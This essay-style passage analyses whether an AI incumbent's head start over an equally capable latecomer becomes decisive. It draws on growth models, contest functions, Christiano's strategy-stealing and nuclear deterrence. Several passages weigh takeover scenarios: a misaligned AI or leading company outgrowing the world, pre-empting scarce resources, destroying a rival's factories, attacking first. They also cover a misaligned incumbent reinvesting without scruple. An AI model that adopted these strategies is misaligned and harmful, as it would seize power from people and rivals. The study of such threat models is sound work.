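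Part of the argument was about who would control ASML. Kokotajlo thinks a leading AI company could buy the Dutch firm, hack it, bribe its staff or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson answered that ASML keeps important secrets in its employees' heads and on offline machines, and that starting again with its suppliers would take even a far more capable rival many months. If a second AI system will soon be as intelligent as the leader's, ASML can also refuse the leader's terms and wait a few months to sell to the latecomer.

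## How growth turns a head start into a larger or smaller gap

A latecomer that is a few months behind could be slightly smaller than the incumbent or thousands of times smaller, depending on how fast the incumbent grows in those months. To see the effect of growth alone, suppose the latecomer starts *L* years after the incumbent, at the size the incumbent had then, and follows exactly the same path. If *K*(*t*) is the incumbent's stock at time *t*, the latecomer's is *K*(*t* − *L*), and the ratio gap is

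*K*(*t*) / *K*(*t* − *L*).

This ratio is the factor by which the incumbent has grown in the last *L* years. The time lag is always *L*, but the ratio falls if each doubling takes longer than the one before and rises if each takes less time.

| How the stock grows | Ratio gap in the long run | Absolute gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every year | Falls towards 1 | Stays the same |
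| By the same amount every year, minus wear | Falls towards 1 | Shrinks towards zero |
| Exponentially | Stays the same | Keeps growing |
| Faster than exponentially | Rises without limit while the pattern lasts | Grows faster still |
| Up to a separate, equal limit for each party | Returns to 1 | Returns to zero |
| From a shared resource until it runs out | Freezes | Freezes |

### Steady additions

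A sensor network of fixed size collects about the same amount of data each year. If two networks are the same size and one starts *L* years earlier, then *t* years after the first one starts, its archive is about *t*/(*t* − *L*) times as large as the other's. With a two-year head start, the ratio is 2 after four years, 1.25 after ten and 1.05 after 40.

Unlike archived data, factories wear out. If a builder adds *a* factories a year and loses a share *d* of its stock to wear, the stock approaches *a*/*d*, and the absolute gap is

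(*a*/*d*) × (e^(*dL*) − 1) × e^(−*dt*).

When both parties build factories at the same steady rate, the gap between them shrinks as fast as the factories wear out. Suppose each builds 50 factories a year and loses 10% of its factories annually. An incumbent with a two-year head start is 91 factories ahead when the latecomer begins, 33 ahead ten years later and 12 ahead after another ten. Both end up with about 500. Benkard estimated that Lockheed's experience decayed by 40% a year. At that rate, the gap would halve every 16 months.

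### Exponential growth

The outcome is different when factories build more factories. If the stock doubles every *D* years, the incumbent has completed *L*/*D* more doublings than the latecomer, and the ratio is

2^(*L*/*D*).

The table shows the effect of a one-year delay. The 30-year doubling time in the top row is Forethought's rough figure for national economies in recent history.

| Doubling time | Incumbent's stock divided by the latecomer's | Incumbent's share of the two stocks combined |
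|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.02 | 51% |
| 1 year | 2 | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 99.98% |

Halving the doubling time squares the ratio. A year's delay hardly matters at today's growth rate, but it is overwhelming if the economy doubles every month. The earlier estimates for an automated economy begin at a doubling time of about a year, so the bottom row shows much faster growth than most of them.

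The ratio of the incumbent's size to the latecomer's stays constant only if both grow at the same rate. If the incumbent is 16 times larger and doubles every 12 months, while the latecomer has better designs and doubles every nine, the latecomer gains a third of a doubling each year. It needs to gain four doublings, so it catches up after 12 years. Under purely exponential growth, a latecomer that grows even slightly faster will eventually overtake an incumbent of any size.

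### What experience saves in costs

A larger stock usually comes with more experience, which makes production cheaper. Nobody knows how much cheaper for robot-built factories, but if they had the learning curve that Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory chips, costs would fall about 20% each time cumulative output doubled.

When output grows exponentially, the two parties' past output is in the same ratio as their stocks. Each doubling of experience multiplies costs by 0.8, so an incumbent with 16 times the latecomer's experience, a lead of four doublings, has costs 59% lower (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The right-hand column below allows for the spillover of 0.3 between chipmakers.

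| Incumbent's past output divided by the latecomer's | Incumbent's cost advantage if neither learns from the other | Its advantage with spillover of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% |
| 16 | 59% | 28% |
| 4,096 | 93% | 32% |

With this much spillover, the incumbent's cost advantage cannot exceed about 32%, because the latecomer always has at least 30% as much useful experience. The incumbent may therefore make each machine only about a third more cheaply, even when it has thousands of times as many machines.

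### When growth speeds up

If the product is a machine that makes more machines, lower costs also raise the growth rate. With a 20% learning curve, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.8 years and the third 0.64, and the total never exceeds five years, however many doublings there are. A leader with a one-year head start has 1.8 times as many machines as its follower when the leader's first doubling begins. The ratio rises to 3.5 after three years, 8.6 after four and 30 after four and a half.

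The simplest formula for growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The growth rate is proportional to the stock, so a party twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The stock would become infinite at some date *T*, and the ratio is

1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

With a one-year delay, the leader's stock is 1.1 times the latecomer's ten years before *T*, 2 times one year before and 53 times one week before. No real stock can become infinite, as this pattern implies at *T*, so something must slow the growth before then. Costs cannot fall below the price of the materials and energy, and construction times may not shrink as fast as costs do. How far behind the latecomer falls depends on how large the ratio becomes before growth slows.

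Researchers who study molecules that copy themselves have worked out when a small but efficient population can beat a large one. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) describes a population of size *x* that grows at the rate *kx*ⁿ, where *k* measures how efficiently the molecules copy themselves. If *n* is below 1, all competing populations survive. If *n* is 1, the most efficient one wins. If *n* is above 1, a population that is dominant at the start can keep out a more efficient rival, which is called survival of the first. This happens, for instance, when two molecules must combine to make a third.

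*The monetary growth order* (2012) extends the comparison to economies with increasing returns, where the most common competitor tends to win, as in biology. If the incumbent is *R* times the latecomer's size, the latecomer must be more than *R*^(*n* − 1) times as efficient to reach a very large size first. When the incumbent is 16 times the latecomer's size, this threshold is 16 times the incumbent's efficiency if *n* is 2, but only 2.4 times if *n* is about 1.32, the value that corresponds to the learning curve above.

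Molecules in a reactor compete for the same raw materials, so the losing population dies out. But a latecomer with its own land and energy could keep growing even if it fell far behind.

Exponential growth separates these cases, and a real industry is unlikely to grow exactly exponentially. If the doubling time is a year at first, a one-year head start gives a ratio of about 2. By the time the incumbent has grown a thousandfold, the ratio is 1.4 if *n* is 0.9 and 3.7 if *n* is 1.1. Nobody could distinguish these values of *n* using existing data on robots or factories, so forecasts of the very long run are much less reliable than those of the first few doublings.

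### Separate limits and shared resources

Growth must eventually stop, and how that affects the lead depends on whether the two parties share the same limit. Suppose each has its own territory with room for the same number of factories, and growth slows smoothly as the territory fills up. If factories double every three months at first and the rival starts a year later, the incumbent initially has 16 times as many factories as the rival. That ratio falls to 8.5 when the incumbent has filled half its territory, 2.5 at 90% and 1.15 at 99%. Going from half full to 99% full takes about 20 months, so an incumbent that wants to use its advantage has to do so fairly soon.

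If both parties draw on one resource and keep whatever they take, their shares stop changing when it runs out. With the same three-month doubling time, the incumbent ends up with about 94% and the latecomer with 6%. A latecomer that arrives after the resource has run out gets nothing. This calculation assumes that nobody takes anything back by force or by agreement, which is far from certain for something as valuable as the solar system's energy.

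### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson used accelerating growth to argue that a leading country could become economically dominant without attacking anyone. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), he notes that world economic growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. Higher output supported more people, who produced more goods and ideas. But in the richest countries, output per person has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. The usual explanation is that richer families began having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a larger workforce. Output could again produce more workers if those workers were AI systems and robots.

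Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest calculates how accelerating growth would widen a modest lead. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both instead follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind, but the gap in output grows. Once the leader's output has doubled every two years for 14 years, its economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. It then produces more than 99% of their combined output.

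This result requires the time lag to stay the same while growth speeds up. That makes sense if each country's growth depends only on its own factories and discoveries. If both countries instead use the same technology, their growth speeds up together and the ratio between them stays the same. The leader remains 50% larger, while its lead in time shrinks from 14 years to 14 months. The same head start can therefore become overwhelming if the follower has to repeat the leader's slow early years, or remain modest if it doesn't.

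Trade might keep the largest economy from pulling further ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest came from five isolated economies with 15% each, the United States could outgrow each of them because it would be larger. But if those five traded freely, they would grow as a single economy three times the size of the United States. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

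Davidson thinks AI could give one country that much. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold, so he applies the factor to the ratio between the United States and the rest of the world. Moving that ratio from 1:3 to 8:3 would raise the American share from 25% to about 73%. The same factor would take China from a fifth of world output to two thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain began with a small share and took generations to raise it. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

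A leader that ended trade would also have to do without some imports. No country makes every part of an advanced chip, for example. Forethought supposes that ending trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. That would leave the leader's share unchanged, and a country growing very fast might accept the loss. But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it, and the others lost half of theirs, both sides would have the same output and the leader would no longer have a majority. Davidson suggests that a leader could withdraw from trade gradually to reduce the damage, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

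A winning bloc might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a bloc could share an ideology or make binding promises, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away. A single AI system whose copies all had the same goal would presumably face less risk of such a split. Davidson thinks the spread of technology, which the leader would have to prevent, is a stronger objection than any of these.

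Davidson himself notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes his 2021 report, and a similar one by Erdil and Besiroglu, as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

### A latecomer with more factories

These examples mostly give the incumbent the larger stock, but a latecomer could start with much more. An AI system that served the rest of the world's governments and companies would have their existing factories to work with. If it starts with *M* times the incumbent's original stock after a delay of *L*, the ratio becomes

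2^(*L*/*D*) / *M*.

Forethought considers a case in which one company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. It starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to outgrow the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion and succeeds. If the doubling time is a year, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion. A reader pointed out that the company could also succeed by starting at a pace equivalent to doubling every 2.4 months, provided its growth rate doubled with every three doublings of its capital.

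In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Davidson explained why the company has to finish before its rivals get equally good AI. If it has built only $100 trillion of plant by then, the rest of the world's next doubling would add $400 trillion, four times everything the company had ever built. If cost follows a learning curve and depends mainly on past output, the rest of the world would then have better and cheaper machines as well as more of them, even though it started later.

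Davidson saw two ways in which this estimate might underestimate the company. The first is that a company with better AI might learn more from each machine, but that advantage disappears when intelligence is equal. The second is the order of production, which could still matter. The company would have built its plant over several doublings, using what it learned from each one to improve the next, while the rest of the world would build most of its plant all at once. The company may learn more from 100 machines spread over seven successive designs than the rest of the world learns from 400 machines of one design. Davidson didn't put a number on this effect. Experiments are limited in the same way, by steps that have to happen one after another.

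His most plausible scenario for the company gave it a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at about a month and kept getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, $250 billion would become only $16 trillion in six months, so most of the growth would have to come from the doubling time getting shorter. He still bet against the company, but thought its chances were better than he had first believed. The comparison also counts shops and offices as if they were as useful as factories.

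### A model of reinvestment in hardware

A lead might also grow because the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. Sytsma's RAND model includes this possibility and tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in technology, AI adoption and AI hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality.

When a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI, and investment adjusts quickly to changes in productivity, the part of the model that decides whether the lead grows has two equations. If *x* is the technology gap and *h* the hardware gap, then

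yearly change in *x* = λₓ*x* + β*h*

yearly change in *h* = λₕ*h* + μ(*x* + *h*).

The sum *x* + *h* is the income gap. A negative λₓ or λₕ means that the gap closes by itself, through copying or catch-up investment. The number β measures how much the wider use of AI improves technology, and μ measures how strongly extra income increases the hardware lead. When λₓ is negative, the lead grows if

βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ).

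The left side is the strength of a loop in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows wider use of AI, and wider use improves the technology that earns the income. The right side combines the speeds at which the two gaps would close without the loop. The lead fades if the loop is too weak, but a strong enough loop makes it grow even though rivals keep copying the technology.

If the technology gap closes at 14% a year, the hardware gap closes at 20%, and μ is 0.05, the right side of the condition is 0.14 × 0.15, or 0.021, so the lead grows when β is above 0.42. At a β of 0.5 the condition holds, but the gap eventually grows so slowly that its logarithm takes about 50 years to double. Meeting the condition is therefore weak evidence that the lead will become large within anyone's planning horizon.

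Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, combining four head starts, from three to 24 months, with fast and slow investment. Each run used random values for the other main quantities, with every value in a chosen range equally likely. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's while the gap was still growing.

A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, λₓ was positive, meaning that better AI sped up further AI progress, so the technology gap reinforced itself. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in 80 of the others. In the remaining two, hardware was not in short supply, and wider use improved the technology, which led to still wider use. The gap typically took about ten years to reach a hundredfold with self-reinforcing AI progress and 14.5 years without it.

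A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached one rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a 24-month one. With slow investment, it rose from 39% to 58%. But the two economies converged in about 20% of runs, regardless of the length of the head start or the speed of investment. In this model, the feedback loops determine whether the gap grows, and the length of the head start affects how large it becomes. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

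### What the simulation counts mean for equal intelligence

The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap depends on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ, so it is not the probability of such a gap. Sytsma varied λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. AI progress is self-reinforcing when λₓ is positive, which is 62.5% of the range and should be about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. By that estimate, roughly 78% of the self-reinforcing runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the other 1,500 or so. If Sytsma had left out positive values, the total would have fallen from about half of all runs to about one in 18.

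The upper limit of 0.50 depends heavily on the guesses that half of all progress in AI software matters for a country's overall technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays beyond its rival's reach. Halving either fraction would roughly halve the limit. Sytsma chose wide ranges to find out which outcomes were possible, since nobody knows the true values.

The count of 80 may also understate the role of hardware. Sytsma put every run with a positive λₓ, meaning that self-reinforcing AI progress was present, in the group of 1,942, even if reinvestment also helped to widen its gap.

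The runs without self-reinforcing progress come closest to a contest between equally intelligent systems, because a technology lead tends to fade in those runs unless something else sustains it. The match is not exact, because technology in the model includes production methods as well as AI, so an equally intelligent latecomer with fewer records could start with a technology gap. The hardware loop also works by widening that gap, because the leader learns from using more AI.

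If technology stayed equal, *x* would be zero, and the hardware gap would grow only if μ were larger than the rate at which the gap closes by itself. Sytsma's values for μ go up to 0.1, while the closing rate starts at about 0.1. So in almost every sampled case, the incumbent's hardware lead would shrink once its technology was no better than the latecomer's.

This is the model's most encouraging result for a latecomer, but it depends on the assumption that hardware gaps close by themselves. Sytsma based the closing rate partly on construction times, but a follower that can build a plant in four years doesn't necessarily close half the gap in that time, because the leader is building too. If both expand at the same percentage rate, the ratio between them stays the same.

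A follower could also try to weaken the leader's loop. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restricted the leader's access to advanced chips, slowed its technology and limited its reinvestment, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. Without self-reinforcing AI progress, a medium-strength package prevented the hundredfold gap 67.5% of the time and a strong one 93%. With self-reinforcing progress, the figures were 6% and 12%. A follower could apply such measures only if the leader still depended on suppliers that would cooperate with the follower.

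The model assumes that AI systems reliably pursue their operators' aims. A misaligned incumbent with no population to support might reinvest far more than a country would. Binder's doubling times are one year with full reinvestment and 20 months with half. At those rates, an incumbent that reinvested everything would double its stock five times in five years, while a latecomer that used half its output to support people would double its stock three times. The ratio of the incumbent's stock to the latecomer's would quadruple, even if both were equally intelligent and used the same machines.

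## Whether the larger stock decides the contest

An incumbent with four times the latecomer's factories could still lose to it. Economists estimate the odds with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the resources of two rivals into a chance of winning. In the commonest version, if the incumbent commits *x* and the latecomer *y*, the incumbent wins with probability

*p* = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ).

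The exponent *m* measures how much a larger stock helps. The table gives the incumbent's chance of winning.

| Incumbent's stock divided by the latecomer's | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 52% | 55% | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 80% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

Doubling *m* has the same effect as squaring the ratio between the stocks. Not knowing whether *m* is 1 or 2 therefore matters as much as not knowing whether factories double every six months or every three.

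Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that *p* can be either the chance of winning the whole prize or the share of the prize won. With twice its rival's stock and an *m* of 1, the incumbent might get two thirds of the prize for certain, or a two-in-three chance of all of it. An incumbent that wanted world domination might be tempted by the two-in-three chance, whereas a certain two thirds would fall short of domination.

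### What makes the exponent high or low

The exponent *m* is lower when luck plays a larger part in the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a contest with a low *m* as noisy. As *m* approaches zero, the outcome becomes a lottery in which resources don't matter, and as *m* grows without limit, the side with more resources becomes certain to win. If two parties test random designs for a new weapon and the first to find one that works wins, each party's chance is proportional to how many designs it can test, so *m* is 1. If they bid for the last gas turbines on the market, the higher bidder gets them all, so *m* is effectively infinite.

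The same resource can give either result, as the digital currency Bitcoin shows. Computers compete to add the next block of transactions to its public record, and a group's chance of adding it equals its share of the computing power. For a single block, *m* is therefore 1. But when two groups dispute which version of the record is correct, the version with the most computing work behind it prevails, and in the long run that is almost always the version from the group with more computing power. A group with twice its rival's computing power adds 67% of the blocks but wins nearly all the long disputes. A long war made up of many small engagements would likewise favour the incumbent more than a single gamble would.

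Open battle can also have a very high exponent. In the engineer F. W. Lanchester's model of combat, every machine can fire at every enemy machine, so each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the other side's numbers. If the machines are equally good and 200 of them fight 100, the larger side wins with

√(200² − 100²) ≈ 173

machines left. The smaller side would need machines four times as effective just to draw. Hirshleifer treats this model as the extreme case of the formula, in which *m* is infinite. Hiding places, poor information and the difficulty of bringing every machine to bear would all weaken the effect.

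Real contests provide few good estimates of *m*. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers usually can't observe effort, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Effort also changes with the score. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball, he dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also dropped games after 31 March, when some teams had nothing left to play for. If basketball data need this much care, past wars are unlikely to yield a reliable estimate of *m* for a contest between AI systems.

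### When the difference matters more than the ratio

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two stocks:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *y*))),

where *k* measures how much each extra unit counts. The two formulas disagree about the earlier example in which the incumbent starts with 120 factories against 20. Both sides build 50 a year for four years and 100 a year after that, so the incumbent stays exactly 100 ahead.

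| Years after parity | Factories | Incumbent's chance by ratio, *m* = 1 | Incumbent's chance by difference, *k* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 against 20 | 86% | 88% |
| 2 | 220 against 120 | 65% | 88% |
| 8 | 720 against 620 | 54% | 88% |

He expects the ratio formula to suit an idealised battle on a uniform field, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference formula suits contests with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Under it, a side that commits nothing can keep a small share, because the winner has to find and extract the spoils. In one of his examples, the side that cares less about the prize gives up and still keeps 6.7% of it.

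Ewerhart gives another reason to doubt the ratio formula. Accounts of military practice suggest that each extra unit of force helps a side more than the last until it matches its opponent, and less than the last after that. But in the ratio formula with an *m* of 2, the gains start to shrink when a side has only 58% of its opponent's force.

But the difference formula can't be right at every scale either. A surplus of 100 factories surely matters less among 10,000 than among 200, so *k* would have to fall as the two economies grew.

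Neither formula allows for a draw. Jia and colleagues describe a version that does, by adding a constant *s* to the denominator. If the incumbent commits 2, the latecomer commits 1 and *s* is 3, the incumbent wins a third of the time, the latecomer wins a sixth, and half the contests are draws. A draw denies complete domination to an incumbent that wants it, which may be all the latecomer needs.

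### Copying the incumbent's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a condition under which a smaller party would keep a proportional share of influence, meaning resources that can serve almost any purpose later. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence.

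The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy herself and win. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

We can apply the assumption to unequal stocks by treating an incumbent with three times the latecomer's resources as three parties of the latecomer's size. If the latecomer can do whatever each of them does, each of the four should end up with about a quarter of the total influence. Against an incumbent 16 times its size, the latecomer would get about 6%. The assumption therefore predicts that the latecomer will have less influence than the incumbent but won't be excluded.

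Christiano lists ways the assumption may fail, including the difficulty of aligning AI, people's greater interest in the near future, their physical fragility, and the possibility that unaligned systems will coordinate better than people do. Most of these are differences between people and machines, so they matter less when two AI systems compete on their own behalf. They still matter if the latecomer serves people, because it has to feed and protect them while the incumbent builds.

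In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected to treating successful strategy-stealing as the default, arguing that an AI system that defers to its users is limited by their mistakes, and that they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users could simply want the system to gather flexible resources and keep the users in control, and let it judge which resources are flexible. He added that strategy-stealing could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

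Unequal size creates a separate problem even when both systems plan equally well, because the incumbent's three imaginary parts can act together. If a mine is profitable only at a size that takes more resources than the latecomer owns, the incumbent can build it, but the latecomer can't profit by building one a third as large. The three parts can also combine to attack the latecomer, which has no ally. A proportional share is therefore plausible for trade and peaceful growth, but less so for war or for industries with large fixed costs.

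### Possession and elapsed time

An incumbent might also take things that a latecomer can't reproduce. In their 1988 article *First-Mover Advantages*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery listed pre-emption of scarce assets as one of three main sources of a pioneer's advantage, alongside technological leadership and customers' reluctance to switch. A pioneer can secure raw materials before others know their value, occupy the best locations, or build so much capacity that a newcomer can't expect to profit.

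Possessing scarce resources is a different advantage from having had more time. Suppose the latecomer received all the incumbent's records and two years to build without interference. If the latecomer then caught up, the incumbent had only been ahead in time. If it still trailed because the incumbent held all the good dam sites, the incumbent's advantage was possession. Building faster makes up for lost time, but it doesn't create more dam sites. Possession also doesn't require a long head start, since an incumbent could take the last good site by arriving one day early.

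A latecomer can often avoid the obstacle by paying more. If it has to mine poorer copper ore at a 30% higher cost, the incumbent with the richer mine has a 30% cost advantage on copper. The latecomer is shut out only if it has no usable substitute.

Satellite positions show how such claims work. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same spot on the ground, and satellites there interfere with each other if they are too close together and use the same frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, keeps a register of frequencies and positions, and countries that file earlier generally get priority. In the late 1980s the Pacific kingdom of Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 positions, hoping to rent them out, but it gave up many of them after objections.

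The rules now limit this kind of claim. A filing normally lapses unless a satellite is working within seven years. The operator of a large constellation in lower orbits must then launch a tenth of its satellites within two more years, half within five and all within seven. In some frequency bands, the rules also reserve a position for every country, however late it launches. Because filing is cheap, an incumbent's main advantage would be having the rocket factories to meet the deadlines. It would keep its positions only while others followed the rules or while it could defend those positions.

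The largest unclaimed resource is in space. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Other countries might foresee this and resist, or the leader might persuade them that it would respect their sovereignty. Even if the leader got only a share proportional to its output, its temporary lead would become permanent.

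### Preventing the latecomer from building

The incumbent could also use its factories to stop the latecomer from building any. If the latecomer's plant doubles every year, the incumbent could keep it from growing by destroying half of it each year. Meanwhile, the incumbent's own plant could grow as fast as before, except for the resources diverted to the attacks. An incumbent that can do this has a strong reason to act before its proportional lead disappears.

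Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor shows why attacking early can be attractive. One raid on one building set back a project that had taken years. But Israel had to find the building first. An incumbent with two years of sensor records might notice every new power line and foundry, which would make its sensors more useful for finding targets than for any scientific experiment. The latecomer could respond by building many small, scattered workshops, though it would lose some of the efficiency of large plants.

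### Whether a modest lead can still be decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that an incumbent might reach this position without a sudden jump in ability. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If AI speeds up progress to 10 to 100 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years to about four months should have the same effect as a 30-year lead had then. He put the chance that a single AI project or system would gain this ability at 30% or more.

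One reader objected to Kokotajlo's example of Germany in 1939 transported to 1910, arguing that its tanks would have swept across Europe only until they ran out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have captured western Europe first and adapted its factories within a year or two. The reader doubted that Germany's reserves would have lasted that long. Another objection was that the 30-year figure applies to great powers. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of world output, so it would have to double some 17 times to reach the size of the world economy.

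Kokotajlo answered that small forces have beaten much larger ones. Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of the income of the region he invaded, but controlled it within about three years. This example supports the case for a small leader, but it equally weakens the case for the larger stock. Cortés also had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents.

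Kokotajlo found the most serious problem himself. He had confused a lead measured in inventions with a lead measured in years. If the world produces 100 important inventions a year, nearly all of them public, a leader with 300 secret ones is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the same 300 inventions put the leader less than four months ahead.

By Kokotajlo's original reasoning, the lead needed for conquest shrinks too, from 30 years to three. But both leads amount to 3,000 inventions, because progress is ten times as fast. A leader that is 300 inventions ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs at either pace, so faster progress alone doesn't make its lead decisive. It would have to find more inventions of its own and keep them secret. Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument, but still thought a company that did 30% of the relevant research at the start could gain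 a decisive advantage.

Equal intelligence weakens the argument further. The old fleets lost their value because their owners didn't yet have the new ships. A latecomer that can design the same weapons as the incumbent lacks only the means to build them in large numbers. It is more like Germany, whose large shipyards let it match HMS Dreadnought within three years.

### Deterrence by a smaller arsenal

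Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the claim that the larger stock wins. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had roughly 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The United States also had a very large lead in weapons that could reach the other's homeland. With an *m* of 2, its lead in total warheads would give it a 98% chance of winning. But McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later argued that any real leader would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of his country's cities as a catastrophe.

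Deterrence of this kind depends much less on the ratio between the arsenals than on how many weapons would survive an attack. Suppose the latecomer has 200 hidden weapons and a surprise attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If each weapon's survival is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. Doubling the incumbent's arsenal hardly improves those odds if the main difficulty is finding the weapons.

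The calculation fails if the weapons share a weakness. One flaw in the latecomer's communications could disable all 200 at once. An incumbent with a much larger industrial base could also build defences. If an interceptor stops a warhead 80% of the time, and the incumbent fires four at each of the ten surviving warheads, the chance that any gets through is less than 2%. The latecomer could hide its ten warheads among 90 decoys, and the incumbent would then need 400 interceptors instead of 40. An incumbent with 16 times as many factories might be able to build that many. A deterrent that works against an eightfold lead might therefore not work against a hundredfold one.

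Political scientists disagree about how much a larger nuclear arsenal helps in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the state with more warheads was more likely to get its way. That year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no better than others at using threats to force concessions. Both results concern bargaining, and neither implies that the state with more warheads could have disarmed the other. There have been few nuclear crises, so a handful of disputed cases can change these findings.

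The latecomer is in most danger before it has a deterrent. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it never attacked the Soviet Union to keep that monopoly. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, the Soviet army was large, and many Americans would have opposed such a war. American officials also considered a strike on China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but did not carry one out. A misaligned AI system might have fewer scruples about attacking and might not need the support of as many people.

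Such a system would also be harder to deter, because it might not care whether cities were destroyed. The latecomer would have to threaten something the incumbent valued, such as its chip factories or power supplies. Even then, the incumbent could keep copies of its software in many hidden places. If the latecomer served people, the incumbent could threaten them in return.

### Attacking first, exposed plant and allies

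Size also matters less when attacking is much easier than defending. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) finds that once attackers have the advantage, increasing it further makes having a slightly larger or better military less important than being the one that attacks, and makes wars shorter and more decisive.

Suppose the incumbent has twice the latecomer's forces, *m* is 2, and attacking first triples a side's effective strength. The latecomer wins 69% of the time if it attacks first, while the incumbent wins 97% of the time if it attacks first. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first, and the incumbent has had two extra years to do so. The advantage of attacking first helps a latecomer only if it survives long enough to build forces.

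Large, fixed facilities are obvious targets. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit oil installations at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and stopped about half the country's production, or around 5% of the world's oil supply. The weapons cost a tiny fraction of the damage they caused, but Saudi Arabia restored most of its output within weeks. An incumbent with spare factories could also repair quickly, so a latecomer would have to keep attacking or hit something that takes years to replace, such as an advanced chip plant.

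The latecomer may also find allies. Suppose the incumbent has four units of strength, the latecomer one, and everyone else 3.5. With an *m* of 4, the incumbent beats the latecomer alone 99.6% of the time. If everyone else joins the latecomer, the incumbent's chance falls to 38%. Governments would have good reason to join if they believed the incumbent meant to dominate them all. But they might refuse because they feared retaliation, or because the incumbent offered them cheap robots and medicines, and it could offer more than the latecomer could. An equally intelligent latecomer could at least warn them what they would lose by accepting, though the warning would help only if they had some reason to trust it more than the incumbent.
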